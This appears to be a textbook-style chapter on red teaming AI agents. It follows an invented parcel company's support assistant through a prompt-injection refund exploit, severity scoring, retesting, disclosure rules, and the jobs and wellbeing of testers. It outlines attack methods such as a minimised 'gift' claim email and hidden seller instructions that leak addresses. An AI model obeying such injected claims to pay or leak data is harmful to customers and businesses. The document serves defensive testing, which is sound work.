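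## Severity, reports, retests and disclosure

During a test, Fernway's assistant tells Lind, one of the two invented customers, that it has refunded $42 for a cracked bowl. Fernway had delivered that bowl to Okoro, the other customer. Fernway's developers can't do much with the odd reply alone. They need a finding, which is a documented, reproducible fault with its cause and consequence.

### From an odd reply to a finding

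The tester checks the payment company's test mode, which shows $42 paid to Lind, so the assistant didn't invent the refund. The tester then sends the same email another 500 times, resetting the parcels after each run. The assistant pays in 10 of those runs, a success rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.6%.

Next, the tester looks for the shortest email that still works by deleting one sentence at a time. In ordinary software, one run per deletion is usually enough. But an attack with a 2% success rate will fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the tester needs roughly 150 failures before concluding that a deleted sentence mattered. After a few thousand runs, two sentences remain. One gives the parcel number and asks for a refund, and the other claims the bowl was a gift for the sender.

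To find the cause, the tester copies the model's tool call from the log and runs it from a script, without the model. The refund function pays 20 times out of 20, because it checks whether a parcel has a damage report but not who owns the parcel. The 2% therefore measures only how often this email gets the model to write the call, and a better email might succeed far more often.

The cause determines who has to fix the fault, and ZwillGen sorts its findings in a similar way.

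| Cause | Example at Fernway | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The assistant refunds a mug when the customer wanted a replacement | A different model, clearer instructions or a confirmation step |
| Orchestration (the code that assembles the context and runs the tools) | One customer's messages appear in another's conversation | Separate the conversations properly |
| Permission | The refund function pays for a parcel the customer doesn't own | Check ownership in code |
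| Ordinary software fault | The function pays twice when a connection drops | Repair the function |
| Product design | Fernway lets anyone with a parcel number claim, to help people who receive gifts | Change the policy or accept the loss |

The payment to Lind is a permission fault only because Fernway never meant to pay anyone but the owner. If it had chosen the policy in the last row, the same payment would have been by design, and the tester would question the policy instead.

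The tester also has to work out who could exploit the fault. An attacker needs a customer account and the number of a damaged parcel, which a neighbour could read off the label. Fernway would lose up to $50 per parcel. Because the function now adds up all payments for a parcel, it would then reject Okoro's own claim.

### Scoring a 2% fault

Severity depends on how bad the consequence is, what access the attacker needs and how reliably the attack works. If each email has a 2% chance of getting a refund, and the tries are independent, an attacker who can send 100 emails has an 87% chance of at least one refund. If Fernway blocks the attacker after five emails, that chance falls to 10%.

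The usual scale for software faults is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out the current rules. An analyst chooses a value for each of several properties, such as whether the attack works over a network, and a calculator turns the choices into a score. The refund attack scores 5.3, or medium, because it works over a network, needs an ordinary account, involves no other person and does limited damage to the integrity of Fernway's records.

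Two of those choices are debatable. Attack Complexity excludes the number of attempts, but Attack Requirements covers attacks that may need several launches because the attacker doesn't control the conditions. FIRST's examples are faults such as race conditions, where an attack works only if two operations happen to run in the right order. A model's random choice of words seems similar, and counting it lowers the score to 2.3, which is rated low. FIRST also says that an account people can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a required privilege. If anyone can open a Fernway account, the score is 6.9, or 6.3 with the Attack Requirements change. An analyst could therefore defend scores from 2.3 to 6.9, and an attack that worked 40% of the time could get the same scores.

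OWASP is developing a scale for agents, AIVSS, which starts from the CVSS score and adds to it:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × factor sum ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

The factor sum covers ten traits of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Fernway's assistant would plausibly get 1 for acting without approval, 1 for letting plain language control its tools, and 0.5 for each of five other traits, including its limited tools and its memory within a conversation, for a total of 4.5. The threat value is 0.97 when a working attack exists but nobody has used it in a real attack, and the mitigation value is 1 when no effective safeguard is in place. These values raise the score from 5.3 to 7.4, which is rated high.

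AIVSS has no term for the success rate. Unpredictable behaviour is one of the ten traits and raises the score, even when it makes an attack less dependable. The scale may also be poor at separating serious findings from minor ones, since all ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated high or critical. Version 0.8 is still partly a draft, and OWASP describes the lowest mitigation value, 0.67, as provisional. But OWASP sensibly advises analysts not to average scores or rank findings by decimals within the same band.

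Vendors' own rules lead to more extreme answers. Microsoft classes a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take privileged actions on behalf of another user without that user doing anything. Read literally, this covers Lind collecting Okoro's refund. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, so its staff could lower the rating, but it publishes no threshold. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts injections planted by third parties only if they work at least 50% of the time. The refund attack would fall well short of that rate, but the lamp seller's hidden instruction, which sent a customer's address to the seller in 11 of 20 repeats, would just qualify.

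A threshold like this saves a vendor from investigating flukes, but it measures risk poorly when attackers can retry for free. Fernway would do better to state the consequence, access and success rate in words, and add a CVSS score for anyone who needs one. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector string, a short code that records the choices behind the score, so readers can at least see which choices they disagree with.

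### A specimen finding

Fernway's report might describe the fault like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can collect refunds on other people's damaged parcels |
| Severity | Medium; CVSS 5.3, for a network attack from an ordinary account with limited damage to integrity (vector string attached) |
| Who could exploit it | Anyone with a customer account and the number of a damaged parcel |
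| Result | Fernway pays the wrong person up to $50, and the owner's own claim then fails |
| To reproduce | From Lind's test account, claim Okoro's damaged parcel as a gift; separately, run the saved refund call from a script |
| Observed | 10 payments from 500 identical emails; 20 payments from 20 direct calls |
| Cause | Permission: the refund function never compares the parcel's owner with the customer's account |
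| Detection | 500 claims from one account raised no alert |
| Evidence | Full context, tool calls, payment references and times, with the versions of the model and system prompt |
| Recommended fix | Check ownership in the function, using an account number that the model can't change |
| Not tested | Claims that an employee handles; claims made through images |

A developer can use the direct call to confirm the fault in a minute, instead of sending hundreds of emails. The detection entry is easy to forget, but it shows Fernway that a patient attacker would probably have gone unnoticed.

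### Retesting a fix

Suppose a developer responds by adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the assistant to refuse refunds on gifts. If the tester reruns the original email ten times and the assistant passes every time, that is almost no evidence that the fix works, because the unfixed assistant would also pass all ten runs about 82% of the time.

A proper retest repeats the original attack enough times to show whether it still succeeds at the old rate. It also includes reworded versions, attacks the developers haven't seen, and ordinary customer requests. The invented results below compare the new sentence with an ownership check in the refund function. Before either change, the assistant correctly paid 98 of the 100 genuine claims.

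| Test | With the new sentence | With the ownership check |
|---|---|---|
| Original email, 300 times | 0 payments | 0 payments, 5 blocked calls |
| 30 rewordings, 10 times each | 11 payments | 0 payments, 8 blocked calls |
| 30 unseen attacks, 10 times each | 4 payments | 0 payments, 3 blocked calls |
| Direct call for someone else's parcel, 20 times | 20 payments | 0 payments |
| 100 genuine claims | 91 paid | 95 paid |

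The new sentence stops the original email but not a customer who claims to have inherited the bowl or received it through a mix-up. The model can still be persuaded in other ways, and the function still pays whenever the model calls it. When a fix blocks only one wording, an attacker can easily find another. Such a fix also makes the system look safer in the report than it is, because the only recorded attack now fails.

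With the ownership check, the 20 rejected direct calls are the best evidence because they don't depend on the model. The unseen attacks are still useful because they might reach money without going through the function. Someone who hasn't discussed the fix with the developers should write these attacks.

Both changes did some harm. The new sentence made the assistant refuse honest customers who mentioned a gift. The ownership check rejected three people whose email addresses had changed since they ordered, and Fernway has to fix that before release. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as performative unless the organisation tracks the faults, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

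### Reporting faults to another company

A customer who found the refund fault would have no contract with Fernway and no written permission to test its systems. Many companies invite reports from outsiders like this through bug bounty programmes, whose rules show what each company counts as a vulnerability.

Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, which matches the view that a prompt shouldn't hold secrets. In late 2024, its Copilot bounty accepted only faults rated critical or important that people could reproduce on the latest version. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separates vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and need protection against misuse at scale.

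Google's AI bounty from 2025 likely pays for the harmful action a prompt injection causes, not for the injection alone. This would explain why two accounts of the program appear to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, while OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an indirect injection that unlocks someone's door among the qualifying examples. A researcher should therefore begin a report with the harmful action, such as the unlocked door.

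Some faults harm people without breaching security in the usual sense. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes a programme that accepts reports of such faults if they lead to material harm. OpenAI's staff can move a report between this programme and the company's security bounty, so a researcher doesn't have to guess which one is right.

Legal risk is harder to judge. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

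A safe harbour is a company's public promise not to take legal action against researchers who meet certain conditions. In January, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced standard terms for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne already had terms for ordinary security research, and the new ones extend to safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which might not count as security flaws.

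Researchers have to aim to find or fix flaws and avoid harming people, so anyone who demands money to keep quiet loses the protection. The company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement. New HackerOne customers get the older terms by default but have to opt in to the AI terms.

These terms cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Fernway adopted them, a researcher could test its refund function with some confidence, but Fernway couldn't authorise attacks on its supplier's model or the payment company. The terms also don't widen a bounty's scope. A careful researcher would still use their own accounts, stop at the first proof of a flaw and ask before going further.

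HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, as one source of the recommendations behind its terms. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system matters for language models because an injection that works on one model often works on others, as the Arena showed, so a private report to one vendor could leave several others exposed.

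Researchers normally give the vendor time to fix a fault before publishing it. The EchoLeak fix took about five months. Fernway's testers need to settle disclosure terms in their contract, including who tells a supplier about a fault in its product and when the testers may discuss their work publicly.

### Is red teaming security theater?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises and 104 research papers. They concluded that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns verges on security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

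One premise is that nobody agrees what red teaming is. The US executive order of 2023 mentioned it eight times but left open which risks it should cover, who should take part and what should happen to the results. Stephens replies that experienced practitioners do share a definition, but relies mainly on a conversation with one tester. The premise holds for public policy but matters much less at Fernway, where a signed agreement defines the job.

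Feffer and colleagues also argue that testers tend to pursue the harms that are easiest to find. In some of the exercises, people had 30 to 50 minutes per task and kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was quick to produce. Experts in two other cases had six or seven months. A threat model and a two-week engagement reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a tester paid to find faults still has a reason to pursue the easy ones.

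There is strong evidence that details of red-teaming exercises often stay secret. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none had a complete public account of its costs. This isn't a problem for a client who receives a full report, but outsiders who hear only that "we red-teamed the system" have almost nothing to assess.

All six exercises found problems, yet none led a company to withhold its model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, and that outside teams often lack the power to block one. But these releases don't prove the most serious charge against the testing, that it changes little, because a company can reasonably release a product after fixing its faults. A better complaint is that the companies often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders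 couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. Publishing the results of a retest would give outsiders that evidence.

In all six cases, red teaming also revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which makes it hard to dismiss the activity itself as theater. The red teams worked on early models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and mostly tested models rather than complete products. The criticism is therefore more convincing when a company offers red teaming as proof of safety than when developers use it to find and fix faults.

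### What a report can assure

Fernway might want to show its report to a large customer. A defensible summary would be: "Over two weeks, testers attacked this version of the assistant as a customer, an outsider and a help-library editor. They found nine faults. We fixed eight, and the fixes passed a retest. We accepted the risk of the ninth." Because the summary discloses the ninth fault, the customer can ask about it.

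The report can't show that the assistant is secure, that the next version will behave the same way, or that the live system has the same settings as the test copy. The number of faults doesn't measure how secure the assistant is, because a skilled team with good access will usually find more faults. Fernway chose the scope and paid the testers, so a customer with a lot at stake should read the exclusions first and may want to commission its own test.

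A regulator may have a specific duty to enforce. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls into this category, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate, and testers can be internal or external.

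This duty falls on the company that supplies Fernway's model. A parcel company's support assistant probably isn't one of the Act's high-risk systems either, which must resist attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs, although the Act doesn't specifically require a red team to test them. The supplier's Article 55 testing would not have found the refund fault, because the missing ownership check is in Fernway's code.

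## Skills, hiring and working conditions

Turning one odd payment into a finding required Fernway's testers to script hundreds of repeats, trace the fault to the refund function and explain it to a developer. These tasks take different skills, and a team that lacks one of these skills tends to fail in a predictable way.

| Skill | Task that needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | Calling the refund function directly and reading its checks | The tester blames the model for a missing ownership check, and Fernway rewrites the system prompt |
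| Knowledge of language models | Working out where a reply came from | The tester reports an invented system prompt as a leak |
| Programming | Sending 500 emails and resetting the parcels each time | The tester tries ten by hand and probably misses a 2% fault |
| Experimental design and statistics | Retesting a fix | The tester approves a useless fix after ten clean runs |
| Clear writing | Telling a developer how to reproduce the fault | The developer tries the email twice, sees nothing wrong and closes the report |
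| Imagining an attacker | Choosing what to try next | The tester keeps rewording refund requests and never asks who can create a damage report |

Few people are likely to be expert in all six, so teams divide the work, but specialists still need to know something about each other's fields. A security tester who sent the gift email once would probably see a refusal and move on. An expert in model evaluation might measure the 2% rate precisely and recommend a better model without ever calling the refund function.

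### What employers advertise for

OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* role is for people with deep expertise in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, and enough fluency in the other to work across both. Most of the job is finding out how OpenAI's models could help a real attacker and whether the safeguards work. The specialist also tests whether agents can be hijacked and spends some time on the company's safety bounty. Much of this is closer to model evaluation than to testing a deployed product, so the job title isn't a reliable guide to the work.

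Microsoft has advertised jobs on its AI red team at least twice, both times describing the work as short sprints alongside product teams. Candidates for *Security Researcher II* (2025) needed two years in AI research, penetration testing or a related field. In a later ad, Microsoft asked for demonstrated experience in cybersecurity and in testing AI agents, and the duties included coaching developers on fixes. The advertised pay rose by less than 2% between the two ads.

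Employers outside the AI industry are hiring too, including the hospital group BILH (*Senior Red Team AI Security Engineer (Remote)*, 2026) and the bank Citi (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Offensive Security Analyst*, 2026). The Citi job is probably the closest match to the work at Fernway. Citi wants people who have run penetration tests or red-team operations and who understand language models well enough to see where they can go wrong. Its analysts test for prompt injection, poisoned retrieval, misused tools and data extraction, and also use AI tools in ordinary security tests. The security consultancy Trail of Bits advertises for a *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic AI*, who would develop prompt injection techniques for reviews of whole applications.

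Contract work can be much narrower. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* writes adversarial prompts about subjects such as misinformation, fraud and biosecurity, and evaluates the model's behaviour. Trajectory Labs' *AI Red Teamer* works at least 30 hours a week for a security startup and must know some Python and have a record of successful jailbreaks.

Of these posts, Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) pays the most. The engineer attacks the company's products by combining several techniques, as a capable criminal would.

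| Employer | Advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 a year |
| OpenAI | $198,000–$320,000 a year, plus equity |
| Trail of Bits | $100,000–$220,000 a year, plus bonuses |
| Citi | $87,280–$212,160 a year |
| Microsoft, later post | $102,100–$202,200 a year, more in San Francisco and New York |
| Mercor | $70–$84 an hour, for contractors in Europe or the United States |

Mercor's rate would come to between $140,000 and $168,000 over 2,000 hours, but contractors can't count on that many hours. When another red-teaming post closed, Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer* page directed applicants to a list for data analysts that stays open even when the company has no matching project.

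Job advertisements are good evidence of what employers want and will pay, and two posts for the same team can show how the requirements change. They are weaker evidence of how people spend their days, because employers have reason to describe the interesting parts. None of the full posts from OpenAI, Microsoft and Citi gives the share of findings that developers fix, which an experienced applicant might want to know first. Citi's wide pay range covers several grades, so it helps little in estimating an offer.

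### Who the interview studies describe

Interviews show the work more directly, but the results depend heavily on who agreed to talk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited 22 practitioners, mainly through public red-teaming datasets, and excluded projects about security exploits. Fifteen of the practitioners were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study is therefore mostly about researchers who build collections of harmful prompts, and few of its participants did work similar to Fernway's.

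Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. Nineteen studied only single messages, although some thought longer conversations would reveal more failures. None had red teamed with an expert from outside computer science, yet they constantly had to make legal and cultural judgements. One couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the place where he worked. Another focused on illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious.

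People who reused an older dataset usually kept its definition of harm. A company that buys a set of test prompts therefore also gets someone's opinion about which harms matter, and should ask how that person chose them.

The interviewees in *Organization Matters* were all in China. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers excluded two testers of textile-manufacturing systems because their work didn't concern harm to users. The study is better evidence of the pressures junior testers can face than of how common those pressures are at a bank or a large American developer.

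### Friction with product teams

When red teamers are brought in late, a serious finding can threaten the release date. *Organization Matters* describes a team testing weather-prediction software that got into its backend and paused the sensors supplying the AI. Managers had at first enjoyed the team's invented disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion, but they later angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the underlying flaw.

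Testers often had less standing than the people whose work they criticised. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern may well find a design fault but will struggle to persuade a senior engineer to rebuild the product.

Some organisations also wanted very little from red teaming, so even excellent testing there could change nothing. An outside expert on a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

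Closer cooperation would help with the late start, but one participant thought that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults where the developers had already put defences. At Fernway, the testers could join design meetings early and bring in someone new for the final attacks. They could also report to the head of security, who doesn't have to meet the product team's release date.

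The study interviewed one product manager and three engineers who doubled as red teamers, but nobody whose main job was defence. Developers might tell some of these stories differently, for example by complaining that testers found dramatic faults but offered no practical fix. Microsoft's interest in coaching suggests that it wants testers to help fix the faults too.

### Distress from harmful content

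Fernway's testers spend most of their time on parcels and refunds, which are unlikely to upset anyone. The risk of distress is greater for people who test whether a model will produce hateful, violent or sexual material, because they have to get the model to write the material as well as read it themselves.

In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22, for *AURA* (2024). Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and moral injury (guilt or shame from doing or witnessing something that violates one's deepest beliefs). One read white supremacist blogs to learn their authors' language, then shared the material with colleagues. Being good at red teaming could worsen the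 distress, because a successful attack meant that the tester had caused the harmful output.

The survey figures are less alarming than the interviews. Red teamers typically spent 15 hours a week with such content, while most of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. People with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse, but exposure accounted for only about 13% of the variation in sleep quality (a correlation of 0.357). Five of the nine red teamers also did other content work, so the survey can't isolate the effect of red teaming.

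Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, suggest why playing an attacker might hurt testers. Actors sometimes take on the thoughts or symptoms of their characters. In a virtual reality experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed signs of stress, even though they knew she didn't exist. A tester who spends the morning writing as a child abuser may react similarly. This argument is based on other occupations, though, and Pendse and colleagues also mention an Anthropic study in which red teamers felt positive about their tasks.

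The evidence of harm is better for content moderators than for red teamers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed moderators through clinical interviews and warns that red teamers could face similar risks where exposure is repetitive and support is poor. Research on red teamers is still limited, according to *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). It is reasonable to conclude that red teaming harms some people, but how many is not yet known.

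Several safeguards are easy enough to use anyway. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes a student exercise whose organisers warned participants about distressing images, let them leave at any time without consequences and gave them a list of places to get psychological help. Mercor makes its more sensitive projects optional. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing "de-roling" from actors, who deliberately step out of character after a performance. A tester could use a separate computer profile for attacks, close it at the end of the session, and then talk with colleagues about how the work felt. Managers can also vary assignments, and testers can watch for changes in their own sleep, mood or drinking.

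Using prompts written by someone else may also help. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have come up with the prompts. Everyone in that survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Most companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support.

A right to refuse red-teaming work helps only employees who are able to use it. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees may not be able to turn down a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. One woman in *Organization Matters* said her managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who complained got other work or left, and the managers considered women more likely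 to stay. This is one person's account, but it shows how the work can shift to another group when one group opts out.

### Ways into the job

People enter the occupation through practice games, competitions, bounties and courses. No published study seems to have tested how well any of these predicts job performance, so the best way to judge them is by how much of the job's work each one involves.

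Practice games teach the basics quickly. In Gandalf, the player tries to make a system reveal a secret password. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to use the game to introduce workshop participants to prompt injection. Players learn how much wording matters, but they know from the start that there is a password to find. Fernway's tester didn't know whether the plausible system prompt the assistant produced was real, and had to work out that it was invented.

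Competitions demand more persistence and pit people against strong rivals. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues entered a red-teaming contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 and expanded the work into larger research projects. A good result is decent evidence that someone can invent attacks, but weaker evidence of the other skills, because the organisers usually choose the goals, build the test environment and supply the judge. A competitor can also do well by finding one trick and repeating it, as the Arena's near-duplicates showed.

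A record of accepted bounty reports is probably the strongest of these signals, because a bounty hunter has to choose what to attack, show real harm and convince a sceptical company in writing. But bounties reward only the faults people find, so a hunter can abandon a dull target after an hour. Fernway is paying its testers partly to report what they tried without success.

A certificate shows that someone has studied a syllabus and passed an exam, which may include practical work. Studying for one can help someone learn conventional application security, which changes more slowly than attacks on models. OpenAI, Microsoft and Citi don't ask for a certificate in these posts. Citi accepts practical experience in place of a degree and counts personal experiments with tools such as garak and PyRIT in an applicant's favour.

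The most direct way to check a candidate's skills is to watch them do the work. Trajectory Labs sets applicants a practical challenge before a 30-minute interview. Fernway could give each candidate a copy of the assistant with two flaws, a missing ownership check and a fault that appears in 5% of runs, and ask for a written finding on each. It could also include a false lead, such as an invented password, to see who checks it before reporting it. This exercise would test most of the skills in the table. A fair employer would pay candidates for the day.

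### What automation changes

Programs now do much of the repeating and rewording of attack prompts, and the best of them do it better than most people. A tester whose main skill is rewording jailbreaks is in a weak position. Contractors who write prompts for a fixed list of harms are probably the most at risk of being replaced.

Automation also creates work. Citi expects the bottleneck to move from finding faults to triaging, verifying and repairing them once models can generate thousands of findings in a weekend. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 58 hours to review the 232 results that Dreadnode's agent rated critical. Many of those results might share a cause, but a person or tool has to check this so that developers don't fix the same fault twice.

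Other new jobs involve building the testing tools. *Principal Attack Engineer, AI/LLM* (2026), a post at the security company Horizon3.ai, pays $238,000 to $280,000 for turning new attacks into reliable features of the company's automated testing product. The spread of agents also gives security teams more to test. Citi, for example, says it has given AI tools to more than 180,000 employees and is now introducing agents across the company.

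Demand seems to be growing, although the figures are imprecise. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* cites SANS Institute research that found companies increasingly automate routine analysis while seeking more AI red teamers. SANS sells security training, so it benefits from that message. According to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), LinkedIn counted 91% more AI safety vacancies than a year earlier. That category includes policy and risk analysts, so the number of red-teaming jobs may have grown faster or slower.

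Automation could either reduce or increase testers' distress. A program can write the hateful prompts, which spares the tester from playing the attacker, but it also produces far more replies for people to read. One tester in *Organization Matters* described a chicken-and-egg problem in which people had to label harmful content to train the tools that might protect them from it.

Automation may be hardest on beginners, because sending simple attacks and repeating them is both a good way to learn how these systems fail and the easiest work to automate. Citi asks for at least five to seven years' experience even at the lowest grade it advertises, though one bank's requirements don't prove that junior jobs are disappearing. A company that automates all its simple testing will need another way to train people, such as having newcomers reproduce the program's findings and trace their causes.
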